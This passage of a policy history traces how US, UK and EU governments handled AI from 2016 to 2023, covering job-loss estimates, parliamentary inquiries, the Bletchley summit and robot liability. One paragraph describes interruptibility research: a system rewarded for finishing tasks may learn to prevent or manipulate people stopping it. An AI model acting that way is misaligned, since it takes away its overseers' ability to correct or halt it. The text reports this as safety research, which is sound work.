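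Minor crashes and near misses are much more common, so data on them would give an answer sooner. Airlines already shared such data, but carmakers had no comparable system. In Recommendation 7, the council therefore asked the Department of Transportation to work with industry on sharing more data. The department had issued a policy on automated vehicles in September, with a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for the states. In Recommendation 9, the council asked the department to keep developing its rules as the technology changed.

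Rules for drones were further along. A rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, but only in daylight, up to 400 feet, within the operator's sight and not over people. Regulators planned to relax these limits as flight data showed how to do so safely. This approach limits the damage from early mistakes.

This method works best for products that already have a regulator. The government could recall an unsafe car, but no agency had to approve a program that screened job applicants. General-purpose AI models, which the council could hardly have been expected to foresee in 2016, fit the method even less well, because the same model can give medical advice, write software and screen applicants. The idea of a specialised regulator persisted. In a 2018 paper, Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, and the economist Robert Seamans considered its advantages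 and drawbacks and also discussed tougher competition policy.

Weapons were the exception to this light approach to regulation. A 2012 Defense Department directive required senior officials to approve, before formal development and again before use, any weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force on its own. The directive neither banned nor encouraged such weapons. The council accepted this approach and, in Recommendation 23, asked for a single government-wide policy that complied with international humanitarian law. That law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

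### Estimating the threat to jobs

The October report has only about a page on the economic effects of automation. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that these questions were important but "best addressed by a separate White House working group". Recommendation 15 was for a second report by the end of the year, and the December report came out 11 days before that deadline. This is weak evidence of the October report's influence, because its cover letter had already announced the second report.

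The December team did not choose between two estimates of the share of American jobs at risk from automation. Frey and Osborne put it at 47 percent, and the OECD, which looked at tasks instead of whole occupations, put it at 9 percent. Both estimates cover what machines could feasibly do, which is different from what employers will find worth paying for.

The two approaches gave much more similar results on who was most exposed. Furman's economists sorted occupations by median hourly wage and applied Frey and Osborne's results. They reported that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. (The chart's title describes these figures as shares of jobs, but its axis label describes them as median probabilities of automation.) The OECD researchers found a similar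 pattern by education, estimating that 44 percent of workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

The most detailed estimate was for driving jobs. The economists listed occupations that are mainly driving, then judged how much of each a self-driving vehicle could take over. They counted only 30 to 40 percent of school bus driver jobs as threatened, for example, because those drivers also look after children.

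| Occupation | Jobs in 2015 | Share threatened | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 80–100% | 1.34–1.68 million |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special bus drivers | 505,560 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
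| City and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |

The total was 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs, more than half of them driving heavy trucks, so the "Concerned Truck Driver" who wrote to the White House that summer had reason to worry. The Executive Office of the President warned that the change could take years or decades, and that the total did not subtract any new jobs cheaper transport might create.

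It also compared the larger estimates with ordinary job losses. In a normal three-month period, about 6 percent of American jobs disappear as businesses shrink or close, and slightly more appear elsewhere. If 47 percent of jobs disappeared evenly over 20 years, only about 0.6 percent would be lost every three months. But the comparison doesn't account for how hard it may be to find similar work. A waiter whose restaurant closes can usually look for work at another restaurant, but a truck driver whose whole occupation is shrinking may have to learn a new one. The December team made a similar point about losses concentrated in a few occupations, and cited research showing that workers who lose their jobs in events such as plant closures still earn at least 10 percent less ten or more years later.

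The team expected people to keep their advantage in work that needs dexterity, creativity, social skills or general knowledge. It was right about dexterity, at least for the following years, but language models soon made its predictions about general knowledge and creativity look less accurate. As a result, the expectation that automation would mostly threaten low-paid work looked much weaker by 2023.

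### Three strategies, and too little AI

The December report has three strategies:

1. Invest in AI and develop it for its benefits, including better defences against cyberattacks and fraud.
2. Educate and train Americans for future jobs, from preschool to retraining for adults.
3. Help workers who lose their jobs, and make sure that workers in general share in economic growth.

The second strategy included one of the largest proposals, an increase in spending on job training. The United States spent 0.1 percent of its national income on programmes such as job training and help with finding work, while other OECD countries averaged 0.6 percent. The team calculated that raising the main federal training budget from $3 billion to $18 billion a year would match Germany's share. At $6,000 a person, the increase would pay for 2.5 million more people to retrain each year. The third strategy included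 longer unemployment benefits, a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and higher taxes on investment income.

Many of these were already Obama's policies, and the Executive Office of the President acknowledged that most of the strategies would be important even without AI. Like the same-policies argument about superintelligence, this reasoning is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to predict the technology correctly. It also has a similar weakness, since someone who opposed a higher minimum wage before reading about AI had little reason to change their mind afterwards. Steven Mnuchin, the next Treasury secretary, soon dismissed the threat to jobs as at least 50 years away.

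The White House's first response to machines taking jobs was to invest in more of those machines. Furman explained why in his speech at the New York workshop, where he worried "that we do not have enough of [it]". American output per hour of work had grown by 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995, but by only 1 percent a year in the decade after 2005. Over ten years, the earlier rate raises the output of an hour's work by about 28 percent, while the later rate raises it by about 10 percent, which leaves much less room for wages to rise. Robots had helped productivity grow, but AI had not yet noticeably affected the national figures.

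According to the Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016), Furman rejected both very gloomy and very hopeful views of automation. He thought labour markets could adjust, but he warned that past adjustments had increased inequality and that some people might drop out of the workforce. His two concerns are in some tension, because whatever spreads AI faster will probably also displace workers faster. The second and third strategies were meant to deal with this.

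In the same speech, Furman opposed replacing existing welfare programmes with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. He did not expect automation to make most people unemployable. He worried that people would lack the skills for the new jobs or fail to find them, and he did not want a policy "premised on giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed". His objection is persuasive if new jobs appear, but not if machines can do those jobs too.

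In a separate box headed "The End of Work?", the December team considered whether AI could replace human intelligence as earlier machines had replaced muscle. Society might then need a way to share out income other than wages. The team called this speculative. In the October cover letter, Holdren and Smith had called general AI within 20 years "very unlikely", but in the December letter they and three colleagues called it only "unlikely". Nobody explained the change, and it may have been just an edit.

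The team also had a vague plan in case it was wrong. It wrote that if job losses came quickly and approached Frey and Osborne's estimate, the government might need to expand unemployment insurance significantly. Losses beyond anything in economic history would call for job creation and a stronger safety net. The threshold is imprecise because Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do, not how many people would lose them. But the plan linked a warning sign to a response, unlike the October plan for watching milestones.

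## The British Parliament's report and British policy to 2023

While the White House was holding its workshops, a committee of British MPs was asking many of the same questions. The MPs gave no argument for setting superintelligence aside, but they wanted a permanent commission that could advise on limiting AI's development. The government never created one, but in November 2023 it hosted the first international summit on AI safety and announced an institute to test the most capable models.

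### The Commons inquiry

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry in March 2016, after ministers failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy. In their first written evidence, ministers listed the experts who were discussing AI's effects on the economy, including lawyers, computer scientists and the national academies, but did not include the government. When the committee asked about this, the business department replied that the government did have "a role to play in managing and mitigating any risks".

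The committee asked four questions:

- How will robotics and AI change jobs in Britain, and is the government preparing people with the right skills?
- Is Britain making use of the social and economic opportunities?
- Do research funding and support for innovation keep Britain at the forefront?
- What social, legal and ethical issues do these technologies raise, and how should the country address them?

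Three of the four are mainly about the economy, so anyone worried about long-term risk had to answer the last one. Price did so explicitly in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He had founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn of the internet phone company Skype.

The 67 written submissions came from a wide range of people, including 61 primary school children who wanted robots to help disabled people walk. The 12 witnesses appeared on 24 May and 28 June. Most came from universities, industry or research funders, and only Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, came from an organisation that studied long-term risk.

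Three MPs also visited DeepMind's London office on 6 June and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They heard how DeepMind had trained AlphaGo, and about an app for spotting kidney injuries, which did not use AI. On safety, the committee's note of the visit mentions "safe exploration", the problem of the cleaning robot with the wet mop, but not superintelligence. Bostrom had counted Hassabis among the experts who shared his concerns about superintelligence.

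### What MPs heard about long-term risk

In a joint submission, Bostrom's institute, Price's centre, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project proposed that Britain set up a "Warnock-Style" commission on AI. The name refers to the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose committee examined the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. The committee proposed a licensing authority and a ban on experiments with human embryos more than 14 days old, and Parliament put both into law in 1990. Warnock's committee was a good model for people worried about long-term risk because it had produced a clear limit on a young science without stopping it.

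The four organisations named on the submission were not independent of one another, so it did not represent four independent views. The Global Priorities Project was a collaboration between Bostrom's institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do the most good. The Future of Life Institute had also funded a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. The proposal it funded, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, promised to develop policies for governments and industry as AI systems came to exceed human abilities in most areas, so advising Parliament was part of a planned effort.

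Most witnesses at the first hearing had little sympathy for worries about losing control of AI, according to the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, apologised before asking whether machines could get out of control as they do in *Terminator*. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist who spoke for the Royal Society, said nobody in the room would be troubled by that in their lifetime. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, thought science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK said that using and regulating the technology well would prevent such scenarios.

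Cotton-Barratt, who appeared on the next panel, said it was extremely hard to be confident about dates. In surveys, he said, the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it. Jennings had been asked about machines out of control, not human-level AI, but the surveys still fit poorly with Jennings's confidence about everyone's lifetime, since someone aged 40 at the hearing would be 74 in 2050.

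Cotton-Barratt advised MPs not to try to settle long-term questions yet, and he did not ask them to legislate against superintelligence. Because early rules tend to stick, he wanted the rules they would be writing anyway to "remain robust to possibly quite radical improvements in capabilities". He suggested, for example, that machines might make small decisions alone but should meaningfully consult a person before important ones.

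This advice points to a weakness in the White House's same-policies argument, because a government's policy can depend on how capable it expects AI to become. Two governments could both have regulated medical software in 2016, one expecting it to stay narrow and the other expecting it to become much more capable. The first might reasonably rely on a doctor to check each recommendation. The second would have to consider what happens when the software makes thousands of recommendations an hour, for reasons no doctor can follow.

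Nicola Blackwood, the committee's chair, asked whether it was too early for research on how people could verify what learning systems would do. Cotton-Barratt replied that it would be too early for most technologies, since research is easier once there is something to study. He thought AI was an exception because its effects could be so extreme. When Chris Green, a Conservative MP, raised "value alignment", Cotton-Barratt said researchers were still working out which questions to ask. Aligning machines with human interests might turn out to be easy, but he did not think anyone should assume so.

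The other witness on his panel, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, wanted "meaningful human control" of weapons. The White House later complained that nobody had defined this term. Moyes told MPs that the word "meaningful" was deliberately vague, to make governments debate what kind of control they wanted, for example whether a commander must choose each target or only a type of target within an area.

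### What the committee kept

In the introduction to its report, the committee noted the continuing debate over when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible. It then quoted the 2014 warning by Hawking and others against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The committee did not return to the warning, and none of its eight conclusions and recommendations mentions general AI.

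The MPs used Cotton-Barratt's evidence, but not the parts about the long term. They cited him on the difficulty of explaining AlphaGo's moves, on transparency, on the privacy of medical data, on Britain's lead in research into AI's implications, and on who should help govern AI. They left out the dates he gave, his advice about rules for stronger systems, and his answer on value alignment. They quoted the Global Priorities Project on employment in the industrial revolution and cited Price only in a footnote.

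Most of the chapter on ethics and law covers the same issues as the October report. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the committee that there was no clear way to verify a system whose behaviour changes over time. The committee thought it mattered little that AlphaGo could not explain a strange move, but it thought a patient might reasonably refuse treatment recommended by an unexplained algorithm. As an example of bias, it used the same photo-labelling error as the White House.

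On liability, the committee reported a July 2016 government plan to extend compulsory motor insurance to self-driving cars. Parliament passed a version of the plan in 2018, under which the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The plan came from the government's own consultation, so the committee deserves little credit for it.

The MPs covered interruptibility, a part of the long-term research agenda that the White House's October report left out. They described work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that lets people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. A system rewarded for finishing a task loses some reward whenever a person stops it, so it may learn to prevent interruptions. The researchers looked for learning methods in which interruptions would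 not change the system's learned preferences. One of them, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Bostrom's institute. The committee presented the work as a way to ensure that AI operates as intended and did not connect it to superintelligence.

The report also had a chapter on jobs. Frey and Osborne estimated that 35 percent of British jobs were at high risk of automation over the next 10 to 20 years, compared with 47 percent of American jobs. Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte said jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as those paying £100,000 or more. The committee recommended training and complained that the government had still not published its Digital Strategy, due in January 2016. It did not recommend anything like the wage insurance or higher minimum wage in the December report.

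The MPs were more worried that Britain was falling behind. Companies installed 75,000 robots in China in 2015 and 2,400 in Britain. In March 2015 a minister, Greg Clark, had promised a leadership council for robotics, but the government had not set it up.

It is unclear why the MPs dropped the long-term questions. They had asked mainly about the economy, and Cotton-Barratt was outnumbered. Blackwood had also left the committee in July, and only five members, including Green but not Stringer, attended the meeting that approved the report. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said in the press release *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (Wired-Gov, 2016) that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*.

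The White House explained why it gave superintelligence little weight, so others could test its dates and reasoning. The MPs quoted an alarming warning but took no position on it. Taking no position made their report less useful as an argument, but it also left them free to make a proposal that would have been hard to justify under the White House's reasoning.

### The proposed commission

The committee wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national data science institute in London. The commission would set out principles for AI, encourage public debate, and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". It would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, engineers, campaigners and members of the public.

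The committee did not explain its phrase about limits, which could mean limits on certain uses, such as weapons, or on how capable AI should become. It wrote that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation, so it presumably did not expect limits soon. But a commission with this remit could have taken up superintelligence whenever its members thought it necessary. The White House proposed no comparable body. Its subcommittee was to watch for milestones, but it consisted of officials and had no instruction to consider limits.

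The joint submission probably influenced the recommendation, since the committee discussed its Warnock proposal a few pages earlier, but it was not the only source. Jennings had praised the Warnock model at the hearing, the campaign group Future Advocacy had also suggested it, and in February 2016 the innovation charity Nesta had called for a "Machine Intelligence Commission". Nesta's idea was closer to the recommendation in one way, because it was modelled on a permanent royal commission on pollution, while Warnock's committee disbanded after reporting.

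The Turing Institute's chief executive, Alan Wilson, wrote to the committee on 21 October 2016 that the institute would welcome the chance to lead the commission's creation. Tech Monitor called this "a big step forward" for an AI ethics board, but Wilson's offer depended on the government accepting the recommendation, and there was little sign that it would. In a letter of 30 November to her science advisers, published by 10 Downing Street (2016), the prime minister, Theresa May, summed up the Commons report as a case for better coordination and for skills in science and engineering, without mentioning the commission.

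The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, about a month later than convention allows. It did not set up a commission. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise in choosing principles and regulation. The society and the British Academy were already reviewing how Britain should govern data and machine learning, which gave ministers a defensible reason to wait.

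### What the government created instead

The new bodies came out of economic policy. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) explains that the government made growth through new technology a priority after Britain voted in June 2016 to leave the European Union. The government commissioned the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti to study how to expand the AI industry, and they reported in October 2017. A month later, the government made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" in its industrial strategy. It committed nearly £1 billion to AI research, development and adoption.

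The table compares the proposed commission with what Britain got.

| Body | Where it sat | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on AI (proposed in 2016) | Alan Turing Institute | Principles, public debate, and advice on regulation and limits |
| Office for AI (2018) | Two government departments | Coordinating AI policy |
| AI Council (announced in 2018, members appointed in 2019) | Outside experts advising ministers | Skills, data and wider use of AI |
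| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2018) | The digital department | Advice on the ethical use of data and AI |
| AI Safety Institute (2023) | The science department | Testing the most capable models and researching their risks |

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was the nearest equivalent to the commission. It could study bias or targeted advertising in depth, but it belonged to the government department it advised, and nobody had asked it to consider limits on AI's progress.

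Official advice in these years mostly concerned AI already in use. In November 2016 the Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, published a paper on AI and decision-making. The paper defined AI as a way to analyse data, build a model of some part of the world and make predictions. Someone who defines AI this way is much more likely to ask about accuracy, privacy and accountability than about machines with goals of their own.

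The House of Lords set up its own inquiry in 2017, run by its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Bostrom, the best-known advocate of the long-term case, appeared in the opening session with Hall and the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, according to the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. The committee's report of April 2018, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, still concentrated on data, skills, competition and public trust. The last of its five proposed principles was that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

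The Lords also concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and the government agreed. Each existing regulator would deal with AI in its own field. In a Lords debate that November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), the minister said the committee's chairman had given the government "a mixed scorecard" but called its response a good start.

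Roberts and colleagues found that the data protection regulator was among the most active on AI, while the equalities regulator issued no guidance on it between 2018 and 2021. No regulator was responsible for risks that belonged to no particular sector, such as losing control of a general system. The government chose an arrangement that worked best if AI stayed narrow, although Cotton-Barratt had asked for rules that would still work if AI became far more capable.

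### Long-term risk returns to government policy

The National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, was mostly a ten-year plan for investment, skills and innovation. It also contained a new kind of statement, that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes it would bring. That risk was Bostrom's central worry. The Office for AI was to coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety, and officials were to consult researchers and the security services about catastrophic risks.

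This went further than anything in the October report, but the strategy did not create a new body for the task or change how work was divided among regulators.

The white paper on AI regulation of 29 March 2023 didn't change Britain's approach much either. The government listed five principles for regulators to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions. It gave them no legal force at first, for fear of holding back innovation. It also planned a central team to keep a register of AI risks and look for gaps between regulators. The white paper gave existential risk from general AI as an example of a low-probability, high-impact risk.

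Roberts and colleagues argued that May that this approach was especially weak for general-purpose systems, which affect many sectors at once. They warned that Britain might become a "reluctant follower" in governing AI. This was a reasonable forecast about legislation, since Britain passed no general AI law in 2023, but Britain moved first on safety testing.

### The taskforce, the summit and the institute

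In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. At first the taskforce was meant as much to make Britain competitive as to make AI safe. In June the government put it under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently written in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to test models for dangerous abilities.

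The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, changed his emphasis over the same months. On 24 May 2023, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later, he announced an international summit. In August, the Commons committee, renamed and now chaired by Greg Clark, listed an "existential challenge" among twelve challenges that AI governance had to meet.

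The Government Office for Science also changed its approach. In a paper for the summit, it considered whether future AI might escape human control. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, though it noted that many experts thought one very unlikely.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or not. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and worried that developers might fail to keep such models aligned with human intent. The declaration also covers the 2016 concerns of fairness, bias, transparency and privacy, but the summit's main subject was the risks from the most capable models.

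More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained before the summit that it had shut out the people AI was already affecting. They were making the same argument about attention that Calo made in 2017, but with better evidence, because places at a two-day meeting really are limited.

The declaration is not binding. Its signatories agreed to cooperate on research and to keep meeting. Several leading companies made a separate, voluntary agreement to let governments test new models before and after release.

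At the summit, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. It was set up to test advanced models, do basic research on safety, and share information with other governments and companies. The government said the institute was not a regulator. Unlike the commission of 2016, it could examine models directly for dangerous abilities. But it had no formal role in advising on limits to AI's progress and no seats for members of the public. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more on national security and crime.

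### Networks or new capabilities

The groups that gave evidence in 2016 grew closer to government over the next seven years. By 2021 Toby Ord of Bostrom's institute had advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, according to *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), a report on extreme risks published three months before the National AI Strategy. The report's publisher, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, later urged MPs to prepare for extreme risks from AI in its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*.

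The taskforce recruited from the same circles. Paul Christiano, who had disputed Felten's view of the intelligence explosion, joined its advisory board. Jade Leung, who had helped run an AI governance group at Bostrom's institute before moving to OpenAI, joined its staff.

Some participants claim a large influence. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* credits Price's centre with prompting governments to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures against it. British universities receive public money partly for showing that their research has affected the wider world, so they have a reason to make such claims. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, written when the Oxford institute closed, is more careful and warns that the account is neither unbiased nor complete.

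Critics also think the field has influence, but see that influence as a problem. *Democratising Risk* describes the field as having hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropic funding, and asks how its researchers can avoid imposing their own assumptions on people with different values.

The rival explanation is that AI itself changed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, and prominent researchers issued public warnings that spring. The timing fits this explanation much better. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes had been making their case for years, yet in March 2023 the government still planned to leave AI to existing regulators. By June it was organising a summit. Ministers also had a political motive, because leading on AI safety gave Britain an international role after Brexit without requiring a new law.

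New capabilities do not fully explain British policy, though. The National AI Strategy mentioned non-aligned AI 14 months before ChatGPT, when few politicians had heard of language models, so someone in government already knew the argument and thought it belonged in a national strategy. Better chatbots also did not make it obvious that Britain should test models for loss of control. Ministers could have concentrated on copyright, fraud or jobs instead, and their choice makes more sense given whom they were consulting and hiring.

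The evidence given in 2016 probably mattered much less than the people who gave it. MPs left out most of what Cotton-Barratt said about the long term, and the government did not create the commission that his institute had helped to propose. But a group of researchers remained who knew officials and had a research programme ready when ministers wanted one.

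## The European Parliament's resolution and EU law to 2023

Mady Delvaux's draft of May 2016 warned about superintelligence more starkly than the White House or the Commons committee did in their own words that year. The Parliament's legal affairs committee cut most of the warning before the full Parliament voted in February 2017. The remaining text dealt mainly with who should pay when a robot causes damage, and the public argued mostly about whether robots might become legal persons.

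### A committee concerned with liability

The Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015, the same month as the Puerto Rico conference. The group was to prepare rules of civil law, which governs disputes between private parties, including claims for compensation. STOA, the Parliament's technology assessment panel, contributed a study and helped draft a code of ethics.

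Under a 1985 EU directive, someone injured by a faulty product had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. That is hard to do if a robot left the factory in good order and later learned to do something harmful. The committee was mainly asking the narrow legal question of who should compensate the victim, while Bostrom was asking how people could keep control of such machines.

Delvaux, a Luxembourg Socialist, nevertheless began her draft more broadly, with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. A few lines later, she raised the possibility of human extinction.

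### The sentence about survival

That warning was in recital I of the draft, one of the lettered reasons that come before a resolution's requests. Delvaux wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, they might lose the ability to control what they had made, and perhaps also to direct their own future and "to ensure the survival of the species".

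Delvaux's timing was compatible with Holdren and Smith's 20-year forecast, but she wanted to prepare for the possibility, while the White House saw the long timeline as a reason to wait.

Seven members proposed five different changes to the recital, according to the committee's list of amendments of 26 October, the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016):

- Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all from the liberal group, wanted to delete it.
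- Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept "a few decades" but cut everything about control, destiny and survival.
- Angel Dzhambazki of Bulgaria kept the danger but moved it to "some future point", and wanted people to monitor AI closely.
- Notis Marias of Greece kept the danger but wrote that AI might surpass people only "to some degree".
- Delvaux herself replaced "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective" and kept the rest.

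Three of the five amendments would therefore have kept the reference to survival. None of the seven members attached a reason, so their motives are unclear. Nothing in the five amendments suggests that the White House influenced them, although the list is dated two weeks after the October report came out.

Delvaux also proposed deleting her own prediction that robotics and AI could eventually bring "virtually unbounded prosperity", so she seems to have been giving up her boldest claims, both optimistic and pessimistic. Marias, by contrast, proposed adding a citation of Stephen Hawking's objections to AI. The Commons committee had quoted Hawking two weeks earlier, but the European Parliament did not adopt the reference.

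Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg, the liberals who tried to delete the warning about superintelligence, used the same list to propose a new recital on machine learning. It praised the technology's economic benefits and raised the difficulty of ensuring non-discrimination, due process and transparency. Parliament adopted it word for word. The three members' emphasis on fairness rather than superintelligence was much the same as the White House's.

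By 27 January 2017 the committee had settled on a much shorter sentence. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) states that there is ultimately a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". This looks like a compromise that combined Voss's cut with Delvaux's longer timescale, though the committee may have reached it another way.

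The liberal group asked for a separate vote on the recital in the full Parliament, which kept the committee's wording. Without the clauses about control and survival, the recital no longer gives a reason to worry, and an optimist could read it as good news. The resolution also kept a reference to Frankenstein's monster that four members had proposed removing.

### Which vote count is right

Published accounts give different counts for the final vote. The official summary of the European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs file gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's work, repeats those figures. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), give 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, and list how each member voted. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability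 rules* (2017) gives the same figures as the minutes.

The minutes are correct, and they show that the mistaken figure of 451 votes comes from a separate vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a recital about the liability of manufacturers, owners and users.

The error makes the vote look less close than it was. The resolution needed 376 votes, an absolute majority of the 751 seats, and received 396. Most Socialists, Christian Democrats and Greens voted for it. The liberals voted against it, 43 to 10.

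Several individual passages came much closer to a different result.

| Question put to the vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a recital on job losses and a possible robot tax | 288 | 302 | 22 | Removed |
| Keep a call for debate on new employment models and a basic income | 286 | 328 | 8 | Removed |
| Keep a warning that robotics may concentrate wealth and influence | 309 | 301 | 9 | Kept |
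| Delete the option of "electronic persons" | 285 | 313 | 20 | Kept |

The day before the vote, Delvaux asked for a reasoned debate on a basic income, backed by expert studies, according to the transcript from the European Parliament (2017). She did not want opponents to shut the debate down before it began. After the vote, she blamed a "coalition of the right", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income provided for in robotics report*. She told reporters that her colleagues had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market", Insurance Journal (2017) reported. Her complaint concerned jobs rather than the warning about survival, which had been removed weeks earlier and which she had helped to soften.

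### What Parliament asked the Commission to do

The resolution, which the European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs had prepared, has 68 numbered paragraphs and a long annex. Its main requests to the Commission were:

- **Liability.** Propose a directive on damage caused by robots. The Commission was to choose between strict liability, under which a victim has to prove only the damage and that the robot caused it, and a "risk management" approach, which looks to whoever was best able to reduce the risk.
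- **Insurance.** Consider making producers or owners of certain robots take out insurance, as car owners do, with a fund to cover uninsured damage.
- **Registration.** Create an EU register of advanced robots, for the categories where one was necessary.
- **An agency.** Consider a European agency for robotics and AI, with technical, ethical and regulatory experts.
- **Conduct.** Take account of a voluntary code for engineers and a model "licence" for designers, which told them to build in off switches.
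- **Jobs.** Monitor which jobs robots create and destroy, and study what this might do to social security.
- **Electronic persons.** Consider, in the long run, a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots.

Very little of the resolution concerns machines that outthink people. In one paragraph, Parliament asked for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". In another, it said it was essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times", but did not say how to guarantee this. Parliament kept the goal of control even though it had deleted the sentence that explained how people might lose it.

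The off switches are the most practical of these measures, but the model licence that includes them is part of a charter without legal force. The licence also doesn't address interruptibility, the problem behind DeepMind's "kill switch" research.

A more basic limitation of the register was Parliament's proposed EU definition of a smart robot, which required "at least a minor physical support" but made the ability to learn from experience optional. Under that definition, a robot lawnmower might well count, but a language model running in a data centre probably would not. Most of the measures would therefore not have covered the kind of AI that later revived the debate about losing control.

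Parliament asked for yearly reports on developments in robotics, a little like the White House's planned reports on milestones, but unlike the White House, it named no advances to watch for. It also asked for legislation on questions foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years, a longer period than most of the 2016 texts covered.

Even these requests went too far for some members who worked on them. Michał Boni, a Polish Christian Democrat who wrote the civil liberties committee's opinion, told the European Parliament (2017) that "this is not the time for strong regulation". He preferred codes of conduct and changes to existing laws. But he also wanted it to be possible to register and monitor all AI, which would have covered far more than Delvaux's register of robots.

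### Electronic persons

Parliament asked the Commission to consider six legal options. The one that attracted most attention was that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause.

A company is already a legal person, able to own property and go to court although it has no mind. A robot with a similar status could have its own fund, and a victim could claim from that fund without first working out whether the manufacturer, programmer or owner was at fault. Under another option, anyone dealing with the robot could look up its registration number and see who had paid into its fund.

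The main objection is that the fund could protect the people responsible for the robot from liability. Suppose a delivery robot starts a fire that does €3 million of damage to a warehouse, and its fund contains €1 million. If only the robot is liable, the warehouse owner recovers a third of the loss. If the manufacturer is strictly liable, the owner can claim all of it, provided the manufacturer can pay. Parliament reduced this problem by opposing special limits on compensation for harm other than property damage, so an injured person would have been better protected than the warehouse owner.

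Robots also probably do not need to be legal persons for any of this to work. Compulsory insurance pays people injured by cars, which are not legal persons. Parliament listed insurance and a compensation fund as options separate from legal personhood, and these could provide most of the benefit without changing the robot's legal status.

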